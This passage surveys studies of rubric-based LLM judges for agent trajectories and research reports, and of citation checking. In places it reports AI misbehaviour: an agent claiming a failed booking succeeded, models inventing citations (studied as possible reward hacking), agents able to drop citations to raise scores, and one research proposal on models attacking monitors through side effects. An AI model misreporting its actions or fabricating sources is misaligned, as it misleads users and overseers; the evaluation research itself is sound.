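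| "Uses the most up-to-date figures." | It fixes no date. | "Uses figures for the 2025 financial year." |
| "Explains the ranking in a compelling way." | It is a matter of taste. | "Gives a reason why two published rankings disagree." |
| "Every figure matches the cited page." | The judge sees only the report. | Show the judge the pages, or put the correct figures in the criteria. |

If a report named the right three companies but had no links, Peng and colleagues' human labelers would fail it on the combined criterion, while a more lenient judge might see the names and answer "yes". Using one criterion for the names and another for the links removes this ambiguity.

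Splitting criteria too finely, though, can penalize a report several times for one omission. If separate criteria cover company A's name, its budget, the year of the budget and a link to the source, a report that leaves out company A loses points four times. Peng and colleagues also removed duplicate criteria, which have the same effect.

The "most up-to-date" criterion is usable if the question fixes a date or a source. Zhong and colleagues looked for similar faults in their questions. Experts would disagree on the "top five" approaches to a technical problem, but the five largest funds by assets on a given date can be looked up. A request to cite "at least two studies" is also hard to grade, because two good reports may have no study in common. Naming the studies fixes this. But real users often ask vague questions, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their rewriting may have removed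 some of that variety.

To fix a criterion that depends on taste, the writer has to work out what would make the report better and describe it as something a reader can point to. One ResearchRubrics question is whether social media has done more good than harm. In the first draft of one criterion, the test was whether the report "talked about different stuff like politics". The next version required "a few key areas", and the final one requires at least five areas of society, with examples such as mental health and the economy. The writer still had to choose the number five, but two graders will now count in the same way.

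It is easy to overlook that a judge lacks the facts needed to apply a criterion, because the criterion itself reads well. Sharma and colleagues want their rubrics to check whether references support the claims, but the judging prompt they print contains only the report and the criterion. The judge can check whether a reference exists and looks relevant, but not what the cited page contains. Judges and people disagreed at a slightly higher rate on criteria about references and about combining information from several sources than on other criteria.

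Penalty criteria are easy to misread because a "yes" lowers the score. DRACO's prompt therefore labels each criterion as positive or negative and instructs the judge to decide only whether the report does what the criterion describes. A report that mentions an error to warn against it hasn't made that error. For example, if a penalty criterion reads "ranks company D among the top three", a report that explains why company D misses the top three should not lose points.

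A criterion for grading an agent also has to distinguish what the agent did from what it said it would do. Under Peng and colleagues' rules for labelers, a plan to do something doesn't count as evidence that the agent did it. A judge could accept a promise to issue a refund as meeting the criterion "the agent handles the refund." A better criterion is "the refund tool returned a confirmation," which the judge can check against a specific line of the trajectory.

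Including short examples in a criterion slightly improves a judge's agreement with people. Sharma and colleagues measured this agreement for a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding short examples in brackets raised agreement by 0.01 to 0.03, to between 0.72 and 0.76. When a language model rewrote the criteria to make them more detailed, agreement fell to between 0.51 and 0.56.

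The rewriting prompt called for a single sentence of about 100 words with added facts, definitions and examples, so a judge could fail a report for lacking something the original criterion never required. That is good evidence against expanding a rubric this way, but it doesn't rule out all help from a model. DRACO's experts also drafted with a model, but they read and revised its output.

### Deriving a rubric from graded runs

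Evaluators can base a rubric's criteria on runs whose results they already know, rather than on their own idea of good work. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) automate this with RubricForge, a method described in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*. They tested it on customer-service runs from τ-bench, where a program had already compared the final database with the correct one. They wanted a rubric that would let a judge recognise success from the trajectory alone when no such program is available.

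The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a general rubric in the style of G-Eval, the scoring method of Liu and colleagues, and have the judge grade a few runs from a set of 85.
2. Collect the runs it misjudged and show them, with their true results, to a language model.
3. Have that model rewrite the rubric to describe visible signs of success or failure.
4. Repeat this and keep the rubric that agrees most often with the true results on 26 other runs.
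5. Freeze that rubric and test it on 62 runs from tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.

The general rubric matched the true result on 17 of the 26 runs used for selection, and the best rewrite matched it on 20. The new rubric's five criteria required the agent to confirm the customer's identity, find and verify the order, fulfil the request with the customer's confirmation, use its tools without errors and communicate clearly.

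Of the 62 test runs, 52 had failed. The general rubric led to 9 false passes and the new one to 6, so the false-pass rate fell from 0.173 to 0.115. This is a reduction of one third, although Quinn and colleagues describe it as "about half as often".

The difference comes from three runs with mistakes that a good rubric should catch. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading some flights but never made the change. In the third, the agent promised a certificate without verifying the order. With the general rubric, the judge had passed all three with high scores.

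But only those three verdicts changed, too few to show that the new rubric is better. If the two rubrics were equally good, each changed verdict would be equally likely to favour either one. All three would then favour the same rubric with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, and the paper's significance test gives p = 0.248. Six changes in the same direction would lower the probability to about 0.03. A test with twice as many failed runs could produce six such changes if the pattern held.

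A second benchmark, the simulated online shop WebShop, adds little support. There the false passes fell from 23 to 22 out of 47.

The judge was also very weak. Quinn and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, as both the agent and the judge. With either rubric, it recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs. Its balanced accuracy on the test runs works out at 51% with the general rubric and 54% with the new one, little better than chance. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have had higher raw agreement than Qwen had with the new rubric (83.9% versus 77.4%) and no false passes. This experiment can't show whether a stronger judge would catch the failed booking with the general rubric or make better use of the new criteria.

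Quinn and colleagues also removed each criterion in turn. False passes rose from 6 to 7 without the criterion about fulfilling the request and fell to 5 without the one about tool errors. Removing any of the other three had no effect. The tool-error criterion has the weakness of path-based grading, since an agent can recover from a failed call and still complete the task.

The method also needs runs with known results. On τ-bench, a program provides these with almost no human work, although final-state grading is sometimes wrong too, as Im found on the benchmark's successor. For research reports, experts would have to read for many hours to label enough reports to improve a rubric and then test it.

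## How accurately judges apply a rubric to long agent output

RubricForge's judge, a small model from 2024, did little better than chance. Larger and newer models are far more accurate, at least when they grade one clear criterion at a time. The best evidence is RuVerBench, the benchmark that Peng and colleagues built from their 2,458 labelled pairs of output and criterion. In spring 2026 they tested 18 models on it as judges, 17 of them with reasoning turned on.

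Of the pairs, 1,615 concern research reports by OpenAI's Deep Research, Gemini 3 Pro and an open-source agent. People marked the criterion as unmet in 984 of these pairs. The other 843 concern coding trajectories by four models, and people marked the criterion as unmet in only 145.

### Scores on reports and coding trajectories

The researchers calculated balanced accuracy separately for four categories of criteria in each domain and averaged the four. These are the results for seven of the judges:

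| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| People (average of two groups) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge in each domain, Gemini on reports and GPT-5.4 on coding, did better than one of the two groups of human labelers and worse than the other. The comparison slightly favours the humans because it treats any verdict the two groups agreed on as correct. If both groups missed the same detail, a judge that noticed it was marked wrong.

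The gap between judges is much wider on coding trajectories than on reports. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, is 6.6 points behind the best judge on reports but 17.8 points behind on coding. Peng and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the length of the trajectories, which run up to 180 turns, and to the failed attempts and repairs in them. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough for reports but unsuitable for coding trajectories. Differences of two or three points on coding mean little, though, because the coding trajectories have so few unmet criteria.

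Even a very good judge makes mistakes on most reports. ResearchRubrics has about 26 criteria per question, so a judge that is wrong 5% of the time averages 1.3 wrong verdicts per report, though some of these cancel out in the total score.

The averages also conceal large differences between kinds of criteria:

| Domain | Category | What the criteria cover | Median of 18 judges | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
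| Reports | Format | Structure and presentation | 94% | 95.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Reports | Numbers | Counts, dates and amounts | 91% | 93.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Reports | Facts | Factual claims and coverage | 89% | 93.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Reports | Logic | Reasoning and conditions | 87% | 95.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Coding | Task | The requested code changes | 81% | 87.1% (GLM-5.1) |
| Coding | Planning | Progress and to-do lists | 81% | 92.6% (GPT-5.4) |
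| Coding | Tools | Tool calls and their results | 76% | 90.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Coding | Rules | System and project rules | 76% | 89.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) |

GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on the format of reports but 86.4% on their logic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on planning and 72.1% on tools, so an evaluator who picked it for its overall score of 83.0% could find it less accurate than expected on a rubric mostly about tool calls. The scores for individual coding categories are rough, however. There are only about 92 criteria on tools, and about 16 of them are unmet if the share is the same as in the whole coding set. One changed verdict on an unmet criterion would then move the score by three points.

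The judge saw the report and the criterion but not the cited pages, so a high score on "facts" doesn't mean the judge can tell whether a report is true.

RuVerBench probably overstates how well judges do on ordinary rubrics, because it excludes faulty criteria that a quickly written rubric is likely to contain. However, newer models have replaced many of the 18 judges it tested and may do better.

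### Partial evidence and added requirements

Peng and colleagues read through the leading judges' mistakes and found two main kinds. The judge either treats partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion, which produces a false pass, or adds a requirement that the criterion doesn't contain, which produces a false fail.

One criterion required a report to use only information from 2019 to 2023. The report stated this scope but later used older evidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed it because of the stated scope. In a coding run, the agent had to combine similar tests into one test that runs with different inputs. It combined some tests and left others repetitive, but GPT-5.4 passed the run because of the tests the agent had combined.

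In both cases the criterion applied to every part of the output, but the judge accepted the output on the basis of only some parts. The drug-company rubric has the same weakness. A report might say at the start that all its budgets are for the 2025 financial year and then give one for 2024. A judge that relies on the opening statement may not check the year of each budget.

A judge can also accept partial evidence that is only similar to what a criterion requires. Another criterion required a table row about one study to include the study's title, a statistical test and a measure of industry diversification. The row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met, apparently because the row was full of relevant information.

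Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake on a report about code-writing tools. The report described filters that catch output matching public code, and the human labelers accepted that as sufficient. Claude failed the report because it didn't explicitly call the filters a necessary safeguard. For the drug-company question, a judge might reject a good explanation of why two rankings disagree because the report never uses the word "disagree".

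Some mistakes fit neither description. In one run, the project's rules required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but the user wrote in English and the agent replied in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed the run on the sensible general principle that an assistant should match the user's language, even though the criterion required Chinese. A rubric may need an explicit warning when a rule goes against common practice.

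### Strict and lenient judges

Whether a judge gives more false passes or more false fails depends on the model, and the same model can switch from one to the other when it grades a different kind of work.

| Judge | On research reports | On coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Lenient: accepts partial reasoning and near matches | Strict: treats optional steps as required |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lenient: accepts partial reasoning and near matches | Lenient: sometimes misses that a step is absent |
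| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict: fails reports over details of fact and format | Lenient: sometimes misses that a step is absent |

These are only tendencies, and even GPT-5.4, a strict judge, wrongly passed the repetitive tests. The three models made largely different mistakes, which matters when combining judges.

Part of the reversal may come from the prompts. The prompt for reports had the judge accept any wording of a criterion's main content, which leaves room for near matches. The coding prompt had the judge fail an agent that didn't follow a requirement "when it should apply", so the judge first had to decide whether the requirement applied. Many coding rules are conditional. If a project requires the agent to update the documentation after changing a public function, a run that changes no public function doesn't break the rule, but a strict judge may still fail it for not updating the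 documentation.

Models from the same company may also differ in how leniently they grade. On DRACO, GPT-5.2 gave the same research reports much lower scores than Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, whereas on RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 is lenient on reports. The benchmarks use different prompts and criteria, so it isn't clear how much of this difference is due to the change of model. An evaluator who replaces a judge with a newer version should measure both error rates again.

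Peng and colleagues tried to correct lenient judges by telling them to be strict. They tested six models on a fifth of the benchmark. The strict prompt allowed a pass only if the output met the criterion explicitly and completely. They also tested a lenient prompt, which told the judge to accept different wording with the same meaning. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the standard prompt.

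| Judge | Reports, lenient prompt | Reports, strict prompt | Coding, lenient prompt | Coding, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

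The strict prompt greatly improved the two weakest coding judges, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, but made Kimi, the best of the six on coding, much worse. This may be because the human labelers accepted clear paraphrases and Kimi already applied roughly their standard, so the strict prompt made it stricter than they were. On reports, eight of the twelve changes were for the worse.

The evidence is thin for Peng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. Kimi's loss of 9.2 points is the second-largest change in the table, and a fifth of the coding set contains only about 29 unmet criteria, so a few verdicts can move a score by several points. The experiment left out GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether a strict prompt would correct the leniency of Gemini or Claude on coding runs. The practical lesson is to test each wording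 on labelled examples, because telling a judge to be strict can as easily lower its accuracy as raise it.

### When a fluent account hides a failed action

Over-crediting occurs when a judge passes a failed action because the agent convincingly reports success. The clearest case so far is the flight-booking run in the RubricForge experiment, where the judge accepted the agent's message even though the booking tool had returned an error.

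This can happen in a long trajectory because the agent's closing message is short, clear and at the end, while the error may be one line among dozens of tool results. To connect the two, the judge also has to notice that the whole task depended on the failed call and that no later call repaired it. The low scores on tool criteria are consistent with this explanation, although Peng and colleagues didn't count over-crediting separately.

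A judge can make a similar mistake even when the agent makes no false claim. In an example that the researchers adapted from a real case, an agent had secret instructions not to reveal passwords and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a payment key, the agent correctly refused, but explained that it was following a strict rule about secrets. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided revealing its instructions. The judge answered "yes" because the agent had kept the key secret, even though it had revealed the rule.

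One defence is to describe the behaviour that earns each score. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study which values an agent favours when two conflict. The benchmark has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments, and the study collected more than 60,000 trajectories, far too many for people to grade.

Each task comes with two model trajectories, one for each of the conflicting values, and a list of visible actions that distinguish them. A language model turns these into rubric items, which psychologists then proofread. Each item has a question, a weight and a description of the behaviour that earns 2, 1 or 0 points. The score for a value is

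score = R × (sum of weight × points) / (2 × sum of weights),

where R sets the top of the scale. If an agent gets 1 point on an item with weight 3 and 2 points on an item with weight 1, it earns (3 + 2) / 8, or 62.5% of the maximum.

For a refund, the three descriptions might be:

- **2 points:** the refund tool returned a confirmation.
- **1 point:** the agent called the refund tool, but the call failed.
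- **0 points:** the agent never called the tool, whatever it told the customer.

On this scale, a promise earns nothing and partial success has its own score, so the judge no longer has to mark partial success as a yes or a no. The descriptions also give each point an agreed meaning, which Peng and colleagues thought a graded scale would lack. But a judge can still overlook the error message in the log, so the evaluator still needs to test for that.

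KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, proposes a test that needs no human labels. The evaluator takes a good output, damages it in a known way and asks the judge which version is better. The undamaged version is the right answer by construction. For agents, KC defines nine kinds of damage to a trajectory, including:

- a call to a tool that doesn't exist;
- a wrong or missing argument, such as the wrong city in a weather query;
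- a changed tool result;
- an early end, halfway through the run;
- padding with repeated steps, which makes the worse trajectory the longer one.

KC reports no scores for the damaged trajectories. Its published results cover only ordinary texts and one judge, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, the small model RubricForge also used as its judge. When the judge chose one text over the other, it chose the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. It preferred a text padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons and 10 of 40 Hindi ones. Swapping the order of the two texts changed its choice for 37% of the English pairs and 52% of the Swahili pairs.

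These figures are rough because the experiment used only ten original texts per language, and they don't measure how often a judge misses a failed tool call. KC warns that a judge that is reliable on text may still prefer a smooth trajectory with wrong arguments. That seems likely, but the experiment doesn't test it.

Some of the nine changes may not make a run worse. Removing an intermediate step counts as damage, but it could leave a shorter, valid run, which is the same problem that makes path-based grading unfair. A more direct test for over-crediting would be to take a successful refund run, replace the tool's confirmation with an error and leave the agent's closing message unchanged. If the judge still passes the run, it is relying on the message.

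### Concrete criteria and overall worth

All these mistakes happen on questions with a findable answer. Judges do much worse at deciding whether a piece of work is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with proposals for AI safety research. One proposal was to measure whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully if it can observe side effects such as delays.

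Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that the same researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. A judge sees both proposals and must pick the one the researcher preferred.

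The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The others scored as low as about 41%, and nearly all were within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they are among the best models at agent tasks. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and was the only one of five models tested that improved consistently with more reasoning.

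Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. For each pair of proposals, they compared the preference of one researcher, which counted as correct, with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person. The two scores often came from different people, which adds noise. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The 77% figure also depends on selecting clear cases. Before discussion and without selection for confidence, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question.

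The models' failures partly resemble the added requirements on RuVerBench. Under the rubric, neither people nor models were supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations still relied mainly on that criterion in 42% of cases. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

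On the 74 pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. If that figure comes from the same set-up as its overall 60%, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, which is worse than guessing. The gap between Fable 5 and the experts may therefore come as much from this one habit as from poor judgment of research.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. This is a fair criticism of *TASTE* as a measure of models' best performance, but it matters less for ordinary grading, where a judge usually gets one call and no search tool.

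Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap, but the benchmark is too small to show gradual progress. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models, or scores slightly below 50%, could be due to chance. Some proposals also appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the scores even less certain.

The best judge on RuVerBench was as accurate as people, while the best on *TASTE* was 17 points behind them. The benchmarks differ in how concrete their questions are, but they also cover different subjects and models, and the experts on *TASTE* agreed with one another much less. Still, the comparison supports using a judge to check whether a report names the right three companies rather than to decide whether the report is good. The people who write the rubric then have to decide what makes a report good when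 they choose the criteria and weights.

A low score on *TASTE* doesn't mean that a model is bad at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the human experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In those tasks the model could run an experiment, see the result and change its plan, whereas on *TASTE* it had only the text of two proposals.

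## Checking facts and citations

The judges on RuVerBench saw each research report without the pages it cited, so they could tell whether a report gave a budget but not whether the linked page contained it. Checking the cited pages takes a separate procedure, and its results are often reduced to one accuracy score. That score can combine four questions: whether the claim is true, whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic, and whether the page supports the claim.

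Suppose company A spent $13.5 billion on research in 2025. The answers can then come apart in several ways.

| What the report does | True? | Link opens? | On topic? | Supports the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $13.5 billion and links to the annual report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives $13.5 billion and links to a page that the company has since deleted | Yes | No | Can't check | Can't check |
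| Gives $13.5 billion and links to the company's careers page | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gives $13.5 billion and links to an article with only the 2023 budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gives $15.3 billion and links to a news story with that misprint | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The misprint would pass every test of the citation. To catch it, an evaluator needs the correct figure, for example in a rubric criterion, or a better source than the news story. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, show that citation support can be a poor guide to truth. They ran a model that checks citation support on 843 medical questions whose answer key records whether a study's conclusion was yes or no. The model's verdicts matched the key hardly better than chance (kappa 0.02).

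### Why the judge needs the page

A judge can't check whether a citation supports a claim without seeing the cited page. A more capable model may correctly assess a claim about company A's budget without the page, but it still can't check whether the page supports that claim.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, with and without the source text. The judges' balanced accuracy at finding unsupported claims was 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The researchers work for a company, Hosho, but they used public test sets with existing labels.

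In one example, a system had to give the average cost of adding a storey to a house. It retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, because the reply looked sensibly cautious. When the judge was also given the passages, it found a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them and flagged the reply.

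### The procedure, and where it goes wrong

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, describe a full checking procedure for research reports:

1. Code splits the report into sentences.
2. Code attaches each sentence to its citations, which produces a list of claim-citation pairs.
3. A program fetches the text of every cited page.
4. Code records whether the link opened.
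5. A judge reads the sentence and the page text and decides whether the page is on the topic.
6. In a separate test, a judge decides whether the page supports the facts in the sentence.

Splitting the text into sentences causes problems because one sentence can contain several claims. "Company A spent $13.5 billion, more than company B" contains a figure and a comparison, and the judge has to cover both with a single yes or no. Splitting the sentence further helps, but the judge can't check a fragment such as "it spent $13.5 billion" without knowing which company "it" is.

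If the score covers only cited claims, an agent can raise it by removing the citations from its most doubtful sentences. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a model decide whether each sentence needs a citation, and counts a missing one as an error.

It can be hard to tell which sentences a citation is meant to support. Onweller and colleagues' code applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This works for a paragraph drawn from one page. But if a report gives the budgets of companies A, B and C in three sentences and ends with a single link to company C's accounts, the first two sentences will fail. Applying the link only to the last sentence would leave the other two without a citation. Similarly, if a sentence cites two pages that each support half of it, a judge that checks the sentence against each page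 separately may fail both citations. Hirsch and colleagues instead use a language model to match sentences and citations by their content.

Misplaced citations are common. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) split answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek into small claims and looked for support in every page the search returned. The citation right after the claim supported only 30% to 46% of claims. For many of the others, a page cited elsewhere in the answer supported the claim. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results the answer never cited. A failed citation check is therefore weak evidence that the agent made something up.

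Fetching a cited page can fail for reasons unrelated to the report. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, list dead pages, sites that block automated visitors, and formats the program can't read, such as video. Academic publishers often block automated visitors. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, got a "forbidden" response from 6.6% to 17.0% of links, depending on the model. In an audit with a real browser, 99.7% of such pages were live. They left these links out of their failure counts, whereas Onweller and colleagues count a blocked page as failed, so the two sets of link scores aren't comparable.

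The link test can also pass when the source is missing or partly hidden. A site may return the code for success with a message that the page doesn't exist, and a paywalled article may open but show only its first paragraph. The judge then fails a claim whose support is behind the paywall.

Pages can also change after an agent cites them. If an agent cites a ranking in March and the publisher updates it in June, a check in July will compare the claim with figures the agent never saw. Saving each page's text when the agent opens it avoids this problem, but agents often cite pages without opening them. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search extracts with a median length of 585 characters. A citation to an unopened page can still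 be correct, but the evaluator has to fetch the page separately to check it.

Evaluators may be inclined to shorten long pages before giving them to a judge. Onweller and colleagues gave the relevance judge only the first 5,000 characters of a page, which is usually enough to identify its topic but would leave out a research budget on page 90 of an annual report. They mention no limit for the support test, but their pseudocode passes the same page text to both tests, so it is unclear whether the support judge also read shortened pages.

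How a cited page is shortened for the judge greatly affects the results. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting pages at a fixed length makes the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher, so they move a window through the whole text instead. Selecting the relevant part is much safer than keeping the beginning. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, giving the judge only the 11% of the source closest to the claims preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

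### Links that never existed

A link that doesn't open may be old, or the model may have invented it. To tell which, Rao and colleagues look up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. A copy from any date shows that the page once existed, and they count links with no copy as invented.

They applied this test to ten systems from 2024 and 2025. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links didn't open, and 3% to 13% were invented. Google's research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3% of 11,309. OpenAI's Deep Research had a rate of 3.5%, and most of its failed links led to pages that had once existed. GPT-4.1 with search had no failed links of that kind, so all of its failed links counted as invented.

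The archive is incomplete, so a real page it never saved counts as invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this error inflates the rates. Amani and colleagues used the same categories and found invented links on all four platforms, at a rate of only 1% to 2%. Some of these links came from the search results, which suggests that the test misclassifies real pages. The lower rate may reflect newer models, but it may also reflect the kind of data, which is mostly everyday chat. Answers there have a handful of links, while Google's agent averaged 113 per question.

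Invented references are also a problem when there is no link to test. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve versions of openly available models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant and 56.7% after. A simple grader trained only on surface features of the citations preferred the assistants' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. A criterion such as "cites at least ten sources" can therefore reward invention unless someone checks that the sources exist. That check can also be wrong, because a reference may exist even if a search doesn't find it. Naboulsi's judge searched the web and marked real works as invented when the search worked badly.

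Invented links are easy to reduce. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests a link and looks it up in the archive, then let them correct their answers. Confirmed failures fell from 16.0% to 0.6% of links for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of blocking and paywalls. It tests only whether a page exists, so an agent could pass by replacing an invented link with a working one that doesn't support the claim.

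### How often cited pages support the claim

Onweller and colleagues applied their procedure to 14 models in May 2026. These are the scores for seven of them:

| Model | Link opens | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
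| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links opened and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the support test. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the sentence that cites it.

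The paper calls the support score "factual accuracy", which is misleading. The judge fails a claim if the page contradicts it, if the page doesn't mention it, or if the judge is uncertain, so many of the failed claims may be true.

When the researchers let agents search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The average fall was 42 percentage points, which appears in the paper as "42%". Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout.

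Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, because the model must track facts from more and more pages. That is plausible, but the decline is uneven. GPT-5.4 lost 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, only 9 between 10 and 100, and another 20 between 100 and 150. The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each figure, and a report written after two tool calls probably has few. More searching may also produce longer paragraphs, where the rule for attaching citations is wrong more often.

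The main results have gaps too. The paper reports 130 questions, but each model may have answered far fewer, because success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% can't come from 130 questions but are consistent with 30. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand but don't name the judge or report its error rates.

Independent studies also find many unsupported claims, though the rates vary widely. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models had to back clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. The quotes fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the cited claims, depending on the model, and most of the rest had partial support. These results are close to the range in the PwC study only if partial support counts as failure.

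Hirsch and colleagues examined three openly available research agents and traced errors to the component that made them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the lead agent, which assembles the final report, introduced 84.7% of the citation errors. Only about 31% of these errors were claims unsupported by the material it had received. The rest occurred when the lead agent had the information but left out a citation, gave an incomplete set or relied on notes that had no citations. Telling it to avoid uncited notes and giving it source extracts instead of summaries raised the share of supported claims by about 5%.

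### How accurate the citation judges are

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., July 2026), Onweller's team at PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, had eight models judge 624 claim-citation pairs. All the pairs came from one long report on 25 topics, including calculus and penguins. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the report's claims, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect or linking to the wrong page.

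One claim was that the Taylor series, a way of approximating functions, is a finite sum of terms. The cited page, from an online calculus textbook, defines the series as an infinite sum. The citation should pass the relevance test because the page is on the topic, but it should fail the support test because the page contradicts the claim.

The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's passes that were correct) and recall (here, the share of good citations that it passed):

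F1 = 2 × correct passes / (2 × correct passes + false passes + false fails).

A perfect judge scores 1. The formula leaves out bad citations that the judge correctly rejected, so the score depends heavily on the share of citations that are good. In this test, 79.3% of pages were relevant but only 18.4% supported the claim. The last row of the table gives the score of a judge that passes everything.

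| Judge | F1 for relevance | F1 for support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.750 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.649 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.724 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.670 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.708 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.726 |
| Passes everything | 0.885 | 0.311 |

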